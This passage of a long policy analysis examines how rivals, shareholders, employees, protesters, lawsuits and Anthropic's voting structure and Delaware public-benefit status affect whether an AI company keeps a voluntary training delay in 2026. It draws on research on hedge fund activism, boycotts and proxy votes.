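Williams and Freund note that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The old policy therefore favoured waiting when Anthropic couldn't tell what its rivals were doing, while the new one favours proceeding.

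### How critics read the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They came to see it more favourably because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also accept that the old rule gave a company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, if admitting it would trigger a ruinous pause.

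Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers instead saw the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In the game, p measures this trust, so if OpenAI's managers stop believing that Anthropic will keep its promises, they have less reason to wait. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

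The article on techtrenches.dev compares the history of Anthropic's pledge with the company's valuation. The pledge was in place when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023 and $183 billion in September 2025. Anthropic removed it in the month it raised money at $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the same dates could support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's value rose more than 40-fold while the pledge was in force, so the pledge evidently did not stop investors from paying more.

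Anthropic changed the policy openly, before following it had ever made the company fall behind a competitor. There is also no good evidence that analysts or journalists pushed it to make the change. Anthropic was private and raising money easily, and newspapers criticized the change afterwards. Its leaders seem to have made their own forecast of how much a pause would set the company back against existing rivals.

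Later events complicate the forecast. In its account of the change, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause even when its policy did not require it to, and in November it did. It wanted to improve alignment and security first, which closely resembles the reason for a pause under its 2023 policy, but Anthropic now decides for itself, case by case, whether to stop.

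### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires before it develops or releases a dangerous model. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

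A clause like this can deter a rival from acting recklessly if the rival would rather have everyone be careful. But OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and companies rarely know much about each other's safeguards. If several developers have such clauses, one risky release could also weaken safeguards at the others. A second developer might lower its safeguards slightly in response, and a third could then cite the second to justify lowering its own.

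OpenAI's announcement requirement is the best protection against this, because a company that has to explain a retreat publicly may decide it isn't worth the trouble. The clause also did not prevent OpenAI from slowing Astra's development in August 2026, when its main competitors were releasing strong models.

### How large is six weeks?

How much a company loses by waiting alone depends on how close its competitors are. When Amodei called six weeks substantial, he was thinking of China as well as the few months separating American companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

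Other estimates of how far China lags are smaller. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models that closed developers sell. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. These comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

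| Size of the lead | Share of it that a six-week delay uses up |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 12 months | 12% |

These shares assume that the rival does not slow down and that the company never makes up the lost time. Both assumptions make the delay look like a large setback. OpenAI had stopped its training for part of September, and RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspected that this had made it easier for Anthropic to wait. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had sacrificed anything, since it might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time to refine them.

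Anthropic's earlier restriction of Mythos to selected organisations gives a better idea of how much of its lead a company can lose by waiting. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. Amodei estimated that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

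In October, Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had therefore led that competitor in this skill for up to eight months, and for about half of that time most customers could not buy Mythos. Amodei was answering a critic and had a strong reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but the dates support his account. The company's value more than doubled between February and the end of May, so it could withstand the loss.

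### The argument from competition with China

The most common objection to a joint slowdown is that even if every American company waited, a Chinese one might not. Amodei accepts part of it. In his November essay, he rejected a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic argued in a policy paper earlier in 2026 that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI.

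The argument is weaker against a short delay than against a long one. If the American lead is six months and China keeps its pace, American companies could together take four six-week delays and still be slightly ahead. If the lead is three months, they could take two. A pause of several years would use up either lead unless China also stopped.

Policy can change the size of the lead. The Decoder reports an estimate from Anthropic's paper that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers stay close partly by using smuggled chips and renting data centres abroad. Preventing that would lengthen the American lead, so a delay would carry less risk of losing it. When discussing state laws in an earlier statement, Amodei argued that selling China chips it cannot make endangers American leadership more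 than regulating the largest companies does.

Computing power may not decide everything, however. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the contest came down to computing power and the race to AGI. But China could still do well in other ways, such as using AI in factories.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks in which abilities it must lead, by how much and for how long. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, because if AI is about to become powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength, it may also be too powerful for the winner to control.

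An uncontrolled American model and a controlled Chinese one could both be dangerous, in which case the best speed depends on how the two dangers compare. A government that thinks they are equally dangerous gains little by rushing. The warning that "China will win" raises the estimate of L but includes no number, and a company can use it to argue against a delay of any length.

### Slowing down together

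A joint slowdown would let companies wait without falling behind. In his first essay, Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This appeals most to whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a dangerous race, but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in second place would stay second if everyone waited, so it has more to gain from proceeding and is harder to persuade.

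Agreements between competitors also raise legal problems. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to conspire to restrain trade, and customers could see a promise to hold back better products as such a conspiracy. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business within days of Amodei's September essay. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

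A company that publicly says it intends to slow down makes it safer for its rivals to wait, but the plaintiffs in the lawsuit can use the statement as evidence of a conspiracy. Decisions that a company makes on its own, such as Anthropic's November delay, carry less legal risk.

Opinions differ on whether antitrust law needs to change. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks that would not need one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. A narrow agreement on testing standards would be easier to defend than one on release dates, but it would do less to stop a race.

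With a legal requirement, companies don't need to trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each company prefers to proceed whatever the other does, but a $5 billion fine for proceeding would make that choice less attractive to both.

| | The rival waits | The rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **The company waits** | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| **The company proceeds and pays the fine** | $16 billion | $11 billion |

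Waiting is now better in both columns, so the company no longer has to guess what its rival will do, and a newspaper story about the rival's plans can't change its choice. But the fine has to be large enough. With a $3 billion fine, a company that expected its rival to break the law would break it too, because it would be worth $13 billion if it proceeded and $12 billion if it waited.

The regulator also has to catch companies that proceed in secret. Partly for this reason, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work within each company, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Evaluators would help even without a fine, because if they could confirm that a rival had stopped, they might raise a company's estimate of p from 60% to 90%, which would make it wait in the original game.

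American law would not bind Chinese developers. IFP, a think tank that responded to the AI employees' July letter with policy proposals, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and develop ways to verify that both sides follow them. Until such checks exist, an American government deciding on a long slowdown would face the same problem as the two companies, and it would know less about its rival than they know about each other.

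## Pressure from shareholders, employees and campaigners

Competitors put pressure on a cautious company just by carrying on with their own work. Shareholders, employees and campaigners have to organise first, and some organise for caution and others against it. Hedge funds have pushed many companies to cut spending that pays off slowly. In 2026, AI workers, non-profits and protesters pushed AI companies to slow down.

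### How a hedge fund campaign works

An activist hedge fund buys shares in a company to change what the managers do. It usually begins by quietly buying a few per cent of the shares. In the United States, it must disclose the stake once it owns more than 5%. It then sets out its demands in a letter to the managers or a public letter to the other shareholders. Common demands are to cut costs, sell a division or pay out more cash.

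If the managers refuse, the fund can nominate its own candidates for the board and ask the other shareholders to vote for them. This is called a proxy contest, after the forms that let shareholders vote without attending the meeting. Contests are expensive and risky for both sides, so many end in a settlement where the company gives the fund a seat or two and the fund stops campaigning. The fund seldom owns enough shares to win alone, so it has to persuade other investors that the managers are wasting money.

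The management scholars DesJardine and Durand cite the fund Elliott Management's campaign at the oil company Hess. In January 2013 Elliott wrote to Hess's shareholders, asking them to elect its five nominees to the board and calling for a full review of the company's strategy. By May Elliott had three board seats and the shares had risen by roughly 20%. Over the next two years Hess sold about $14.1 billion of assets and spent $6.5 billion of the proceeds to buy back its own shares.

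Shareholders had gained 48.4% by August 2014. By February 2020 they were 5.4% worse off than when Elliott arrived, although oil prices had collapsed in the meantime.

### Why funds choose responsible companies

Companies publicise their good works to impress customers, staff and regulators, but hedge funds notice too. DesJardine, Marti and Durand (2020), in *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms*, argue that these funds treat spending on corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as environmental and community projects, as a sign that managers waste money. Publicising CSR may therefore attract an investor who wants to cut it. The researchers call this a reaction cost, meaning the harm to a company when a truthful signal also reaches an unintended audience.

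RSM's *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR* describes a study of 506 American campaigns from 2000 to 2016. An average company had a 3.04% chance of becoming a target. The chance was 5.11% for a company whose corporate social responsibility (CSR) score was two standard deviations above average (roughly the top fortieth, if scores follow a bell curve). That is a large relative increase, but funds still left alone about 95% of companies with such high scores.

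Funds could be drawn to responsible companies for some other reason, such as the companies having plenty of cash, but two further results make the researchers' explanation more likely. The link was weaker in industries where high CSR spending was normal, and stronger at companies that described their finances vaguely. DesJardine and colleagues explain that investors who can't tell managers' aims from the accounts look for clues in what else managers spend money on. One fund manager they interviewed called CSR "wasteful", and another spoke of "cutting the fat".

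A fund could see a safety delay the way it sees CSR, as money spent now for a distant and uncertain benefit, even though a delay is not CSR in the usual sense. If so, a company should face less pressure over a delay when other AI companies are delaying too. Telling shareholders how long the delay will last and roughly what it will cost should also help, because a fund would then find it harder to present the delay as a sign of careless management.

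In the best-known case, Emmanuel Faber, chief executive of the French food company Danone, lost his job in 2021 under pressure from activist funds. He had made Danone a leader in corporate social responsibility, but its shares had done worse than those of its main rivals, so the funds also had a financial complaint.

Press coverage also affects which companies activist funds target. *Under the spotlight* (Young, 2024) examined 4,966 campaigns against 2,656 companies between 2000 and 2014. Each additional news outlet that covered a company was associated with almost 16% higher odds that an activist would target it the following year. The outlets all belonged to the Dow Jones news archive, which includes the *Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*, so one more outlet was a considerable increase in coverage. The total number of articles made almost no difference, but their tone mattered. Ten very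 negative articles were associated with about 32% higher odds, and ten very positive ones with about 15% higher odds.

Bad press lowers what investors expect of a company, which leaves more room for the share price to rise when a hedge fund steps in. Coverage also helps the fund win support. Young compared similar campaigns and found that the target's shares rose 1.71 percentage points more over two days when the press covered the campaign's announcement. Reporters and hedge funds may both be drawn to companies in trouble, and Young could account only for the kinds of trouble that appear in financial data. Still, hostile coverage of a safety delay could matter even if the directors ignore it, because a hedge fund may respond to it.

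### What happens to the companies afterwards

*Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism* (DesJardine and Durand, 2020) followed 1,324 companies that hedge funds had targeted between 2000 and 2016. It compared them with 7,670 other companies, then with 1,324 close matches in industry, size and finances, and both comparisons gave similar results.

| | Early change | Change after five years |
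|---|---|---|
| Company value | +7.7% (one year) | −9.7% |
| Social performance score | −18% (two years) | −25% |
| Research and development spending | −6% (one year) | −9% |
| Jobs | −4.5% (one year) | −7.0% |

The chief executive of a very large multinational told researchers that when a fund arrived, he instructed managers to spend the next nine months working only on things that directly affected short-term profit. Managers at an AI company given the same instruction would struggle to justify moving 100 engineers to safety work.

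The long-run fall in value is the least certain result, because funds tend to pick companies that are already struggling, and matching companies on past accounts may not capture everything a fund has noticed. *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Baker, 2021) used a method designed to account for how funds choose their targets and found no significant long-term returns and no improvement in operating performance. But it too found that the companies paid out more to shareholders, invested less and employed fewer people. So the evidence that funds reduce long-term spending is stronger than the evidence that they leave shareholders poorer.

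A hedge fund would not necessarily push an AI company to go faster. Data centres are also a long-term investment with uncertain returns, and a fund that wants cash might ask a company to build fewer of them. That could slow AI development more than a six-week delay would. Spending on monitoring, security and alignment is at greater risk, because a fund could call it waste without asking the company to slow its race for better models.

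Most companies that build the leading models have some protection from shareholder pressure. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and insiders at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to defeat a proxy contest. Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, have neither protection.

### Protests and share prices

Campaigners who own no shares can still try to influence the people who do. Sociologists tested this with an event study of 342 protests against listed American companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They measured abnormal returns from 20 trading days before each protest, because activists often announce their plans in advance, to five days after it. The average abnormal return was -1.03%. Excluding protests that coincided with other company news, such as earnings announcements or lawsuits, it was -0.40%, which was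 still statistically significant.

How far shares fell depended on what the protest was about. They fell about four percentage points further when it concerned workers and about five and a half points further when it concerned consumers, probably because a company can't function without either group. The size of the crowd, the number of organisations involved and calls for a boycott made no significant difference. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further loss of about a tenth of a percentage point. Companies that had been in the news a lot beforehand lost less, presumably because investors already knew their faults.

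Because the window opens 20 days early, the method can count part of the share price fall caused by a scandal as an effect of the protest that the scandal provoked. The sample also leaves out protests that the newspaper did not cover, so the average protest probably lowers share prices by less than these figures.

The sample included 38 protests about nuclear threats and safety, the nearest equivalent to protests about AI. In the best-known nuclear campaign, activists opposed a plant that the Long Island Lighting Company was building at Shoreham, New York. Local opinion favoured the plant at first, but after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, activists turned an argument about energy supply into one about safety and evacuation. Costs rose until the company abandoned the project. Embarrassing the company would probably not have been enough to stop the plant, but opponents could also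 use the licensing process to delay it. Companies in the United States do not need a regulator's licence to train an AI model.

### What companies concede to a boycott

Boycotts also work mainly through the press. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that a typical boycott barely affects sales, because people seldom change their shopping habits and many boycotters were never customers. Media coverage predicts a boycott's success better than the number of petition signatures does.

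Newer research is more pessimistic about boycotts. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) reports that boycotts and protests have little effect on retailers, and that any effect fades within a few weeks. It suggests that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. King himself said in 2017 that companies might do better to wait for a boycott to pass, since so many boycotts were competing for attention.

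A company can also respond to a boycott without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted prosocial claims (press releases about good deeds such as charitable gifts or environmental projects) at 221 companies that faced boycotts. The average rose from 2.4 before the boycott to 3.4 afterwards, while at similar companies that faced no boycott it fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of such claims.

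These announcements usually avoid the subject of the complaint. A company that campaigners accuse of killing dolphins might publicise its donations to schools, improving its image without admitting that the campaigners have a point. An AI company could likewise respond to demands for a pause by funding university safety research, which might be valuable but would leave the training schedule unchanged.

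The same study found that admired companies that had already made many such claims responded less than others, as if their past good works protected them. Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful AI company, so by this reasoning it might feel less need to answer its critics. But some of those critics once took that reputation seriously, and losing their support could harm the company more than losing the support of people who barely know it.

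### Shareholder proposals about AI

Investors who want more caution can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most American shareholder proposals do not bind the board even if they pass, and many ask only for a report. In 2026, for instance, investors asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how they would meet their climate commitments despite AI's energy use, according to Insurance Journal (2026). All three boards opposed the request.

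Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) counted eight AI proposals that year at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. None of the votes at the four big technology companies produced a majority.

| Company | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Ten shareholder proposals in 2026 | All failed |
| Meta | Ten in 2026, including one on how it uses data for AI | All failed by wide margins |
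| Amazon | Several in 2026, including one on data centres and climate | None passed |
| Microsoft | A report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | Just over 26% in 2025; a new vote on 8 December 2026 |

The Meta and Amazon results come from Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* and its report on Amazon's meeting. The Microsoft figure comes from the proposal's supporters, in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). They report that the investors behind the new proposal hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million the year before.

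At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' shares decide shareholder votes. Alphabet's Class B shares, most of which belong to its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) shows that a proposal to give every share one vote received 31% support, but would have received an estimated 96% without the Class B shares.

Those two figures imply that Class B holders cast roughly two-thirds of the votes. Any proposal they oppose can therefore win no more than about a third, even if every other investor supports it. Tripling the published figure gives a rough estimate of support among the other shareholders. If an AI safety proposal at Alphabet received 10%, about 30% of the remaining votes would have been in favour.

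Shareholder proposals also fail at companies that no founder controls. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so the 26% vote there is close to a true measure of support. IBM has none either, and an AI proposal there received only 2.4%. Many investors evidently think that these proposals are unnecessary or that managers should decide these matters.

Shareholder proposals are also becoming less common. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) puts the total at about 789, down from 951 in 2025. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026), from the same forum, reports that investors had filed 275 environmental and social proposals by the end of June, 43% fewer than a year earlier.

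One reason is a change at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. A company that wanted to keep a proposal off the ballot used to ask SEC staff whether they agreed it could. In 2026 the staff largely stopped answering, which left companies to decide with less supervision. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* describes the effect at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals, four of which still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

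Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, even as the SEC moves to end federal oversight of such proposals (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

### The campaign of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies began the year's most visible campaign with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Unlike the OpenAI staff letter of 2023, it addressed a government rather than an employer.

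In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes the accusation that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Because Hubinger still worked at the company, he was harder to dismiss as disgruntled than Coxon.

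Amodei's first essay came out on 12 September, a few days after these posts. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) ("US technology leaders call for slower AI development, AI shares fall worldwide") that the posts had caused an uproar and prompted AI leaders to respond.

The pressure increased in November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Claims Journal* reported that the plaintiffs wanted to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety then declared in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

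On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Nolan reports that they demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement and that Coxon spoke to them. Several other prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, some because they believed it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Eleven days after the protest, Amodei announced the training delay.

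| Pressure | What a company did next | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | OpenAI disclosed a training pause on 18 August | None. OpenAI gave its own security findings as the reason |
| Resignation and extinction estimate, early September | Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September | Phoenix reported that the posts prompted AI leaders to respond |
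| Lawsuit, statement and protest, November | Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November | None for the delay. Amodei called it proactive |
| The same criticism of self-improvement | Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic said it would try out a 14-day version | Nolan wrote that the proposal was meant to address some of the critics' concerns |

Phoenix's account of September is plausible, because Amodei responded within days and the dispute was widely reported. But the reporter may have inferred the cause only from the order of events. Amodei's proposals for coordination and outside evaluators probably took more than a few days to work out, so the resignation may have affected the essay's timing more than its content. The July letter may also have had some influence, since the essay's title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, closely resembles the letter's.

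The case that the November protest caused the delay is weaker. Anthropic had already paused some training in the summer, before Coxon resigned, and had been moving staff to safety work for months. It would also be hard to reschedule a large training run and reassign more than 100 people in eleven days. But Amodei had good reason to call the delay proactive whatever its cause, because a company that admits giving in to a protest invites more of them. The criticism could have persuaded managers to go ahead with a delay they were already considering, and only people inside Anthropic would know whether it did.

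The protest also had few of the features that made protests hurt share prices in the older research. It was not mainly about workers or consumers, and the press had already covered Anthropic so heavily that investors could have learned little from the protest. Investors who ignored 100 outsiders protesting might still worry when several senior researchers resign, because an AI company depends on a small number of skilled researchers.

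### From announcing a delay to keeping it

Press attention works well for getting a company to announce a decision, which gives campaigners a victory and the company some relief, but keeping to the decision takes longer. If public interest in a protest fades within a few weeks, as it does with protests against retailers, it will be gone before Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks ends. Managers who start training early might then face less criticism than they did in November.

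Pressure protects a decision for longer when someone can detect a breach and impose consequences for it. Employees are in the best position to do this. They would know if a training run had quietly begun, and those Anthropic moved to safety projects would know whether the work was finished. They can also resign at any time, so they keep their leverage after reporters lose interest. Semafor's parody of a prospectus lists as a risk that employees are free to post alarming things online, and adds that they might leave if the company stopped them.

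Employees have limited leverage. A company can replace one researcher more easily than it can replace hundreds, and those who leave can no longer see what it is doing. Staff who own Anthropic shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet. The September resignation forced a public argument, but Anthropic's only firm commitment in the essay that followed was to bring in outside evaluators.

Unlike protesters or employees, a court could order a company to stop. The November lawsuit seeks such an order, but a case against five large companies could take years, and it is far from clear that a judge would use a law about business practices to halt a whole field of research. The plaintiffs also cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If that argument succeeds, executives will have a reason to say less about danger. A narrower case might do more to support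 cautious decisions. Customers who had relied on a specific safety promise could argue that the company misled them by breaking it, which would make precise promises more expensive to abandon.

Shareholder proposals rarely force a company to act, but investors can file them again every year. They could ask for an annual account of each delay, with the planned and actual dates. A company could provide this with little effort, and would then find it harder to shorten a delay unnoticed. Such a proposal would probably be more useful than one asking for the delay itself.

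Investors who favour caution can also seek board seats, as hedge funds do. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats after arguing that the oil company was unprepared for a move away from fossil fuels. It succeeded because large pension funds and asset managers voted with it, and because it presented climate change as a threat to profits. An investor could similarly argue at Microsoft or Amazon that AI accidents threaten profits, but at Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic the insiders could vote down its nominees.

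## Ownership, voting rights and disclosure as protection

Anthropic's founders could outvote a hedge fund that wanted the next training run to start early. To protect a cautious decision, directors also need to be legally free to put safety ahead of profit, and a company can defend a delay more easily if it warned investors about delays before selling them shares. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is a useful example because the company had to describe both its voting rules and its risks.

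### How Anthropic divides its votes

Lichtenberg describes who holds each of Anthropic's five classes of shares. Some classes give their owners an economic stake, meaning a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
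| F | The seven co-founders together | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and Anthropic can't dilute its 50.1% by issuing more stock. The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the founders wanted extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. It also reported, in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan.

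New investors also accepted the terms. AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. So investors wanted the shares at $83, but might have paid more for shares with real voting power.

The founders could still lose control in two ways. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. And if a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, Anthropic divides the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders split 60 to 40, the final result is also 60 to 40, so outside investors' votes can affect the outcome. With seven founders, a yes-or-no question always produces a majority unless someone abstains or has left. But the founders might fall out over an issue like a long and expensive safety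 delay.

### Who could end a training delay

Outside shareholders don't vote on training schedules, and at Anthropic they don't choose the board either. The trust and the founders together elect every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Start training early, or extend the delay | Stay in office against the wishes of most directors |
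| Board | Overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Stop the trust from removing the directors it chose |
| Trustees | Elect and remove most of the directors | Manage the company or set its strategy |
| Founders, voting together | Elect the other directors and decide general shareholder votes | Remove the trust's directors by themselves |
| Outside investors | Sell their shares, or sue | Win a vote that the founders oppose |

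If investors turned against the delay, they could not end it by voting. If Amodei wanted to end it early, the board could forbid it, and the trustees could replace directors who failed to do so. But the trustees would first have to learn of the plan, decide that it was wrong and find new directors, and a six-week delay could be over by then. The trust therefore protects a short delay mainly through the directors it has already chosen, such as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom it chose in April 2026.

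Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees may be better at noticing that managers have broken a promise than at judging whether six weeks of alignment work was enough.

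If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the founders would need the employees' support, which may give employees a veto. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Many Anthropic employees joined because of its caution, and they may refuse to help weaken the trust. But they also own stock, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

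Directors whom shareholders cannot remove may still care about news coverage. Bednar, Boivie and Prince found that companies with more independent directors changed their strategies more after bad press. Anthropic's trust picks directors for their independence, so the company's board may be protected from investors but still sensitive to press coverage.

### What shareholders can sue for in Delaware

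Anthropic is a Delaware company. Even at an ordinary Delaware company, a shareholder would have trouble winning a lawsuit over a six-week delay. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome. The directors could argue that a stolen model or a serious accident would cost shareholders far more than the delay.

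Directors would be in legal trouble only if they admitted that shareholders would never benefit. In a 2010 dispute between eBay and the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, a Delaware judge ruled that a for-profit company may not openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

Public benefit status largely removes that difficulty. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A six-week delay passes that test easily, and a two-year delay might.

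Shareholders can sue if they think the directors did not balance these interests at all. To bring such a case against a listed company, they must together own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, 2% was worth about $38 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. That amount bought fewer than 19,000 shares, so many funds could bring a case, though they would probably lose.

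An investor who wanted more caution could also sue, arguing that the directors had ignored the public when they ended a delay, but the same lenient standard would protect the directors. People outside the company, including anyone a dangerous model might harm, cannot sue under these rules because the directors owe them no enforceable duty.

The law therefore allows directors to be cautious but does little to make them so. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, has long doubted that such permission is enough. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that corporate leaders have little incentive to help other groups at shareholders' expense, whatever their company's stated purpose. Tallarita discussed Anthropic's filing on a podcast in November. The topics listed in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier,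 2026) include what would make safety commitments last when they conflict with profit.

The statute also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. That report would be a natural place for the account of past delays that shareholders could ask for, although the statute doesn't require that much detail.

A company can also give up its public benefit status. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 it has required the same approval as for most other charter changes, from the board and a majority of the voting shares. Unless Anthropic's charter requires a larger vote, the founders could supply the votes, but directors chosen by the trust would first have to agree.

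### How a warning protects a later decision

American securities law gives a company a strong reason to be frank in its prospectus. People who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or omission, and they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had told investors nothing about delays and its shares had collapsed after the announcement of 30 November, it would probably have faced shareholder lawsuits that were hard to defend.

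A warning also changes what investors expect. Those who dislike the risk can stay away, and those who buy anyway have less reason to feel betrayed. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quote many of the warnings, several of which would weaken complaints that investors might otherwise make.

| What Anthropic told investors | A complaint this weakens |
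|---|---|
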